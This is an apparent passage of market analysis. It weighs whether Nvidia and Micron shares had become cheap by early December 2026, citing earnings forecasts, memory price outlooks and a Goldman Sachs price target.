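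The part of Tully's case that depended on Huang's departure weakened on 23 November. Yet by the estimate above, Nvidia's shares were worth less on 4 December, with Huang back in charge, than when Tully wrote. Investors must therefore have had other reasons to stay away, plausibly the financial controls, the chip smuggling that senators had questioned Huang about on 3 December, and OpenAI's weak figures.

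On the other reading, the argument was still untested, because the analysts who called the shares cheap were making a claim about profits in 2027 and later, which seven weeks of falling prices can't disprove. Nvidia's profits were still rising, and forecasts of them apparently were too. In November 2026 its forward ratio was so low that earnings could fall short of forecasts by about half before a buyer had paid more than the market's multiple. In October the equivalent shortfall was 7% at best. If the forecasts were even roughly right, the shares had become much cheaper.

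This reading is right about what the evidence can prove, but a believer can always say that the real test comes later, however far the price falls. Investors also can't wait for certainty, since share prices can fall long before profits do, as Micron's did in 2018.

The argument was at more immediate risk for Micron because the outlook for memory prices had begun to weaken. Moadel (2026), in *Micron Falls 7%*, linked a fall on 25 November to a less optimistic forecast for DRAM prices and a threat of new tariffs. South later also warned about NAND prices. Neither was evidence that prices had halved, roughly the fall needed to remove Micron's October discount.

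Micron's share price already reflected a very deep slump in earnings. Under the same assumptions as the October calculation, a price of $708 was consistent with earnings falling 68% after one very good year, to about $54 per share, and never recovering. The October price had implied a 58% fall.

Goldman Sachs decided that investors had become too pessimistic. The bank had worried in October that Micron was falling behind in flash memory, but South reported that it now recommended the shares, with a target of $1,100. That was about 55% above the estimated price on 4 December and 25% above what the October buyer had paid.
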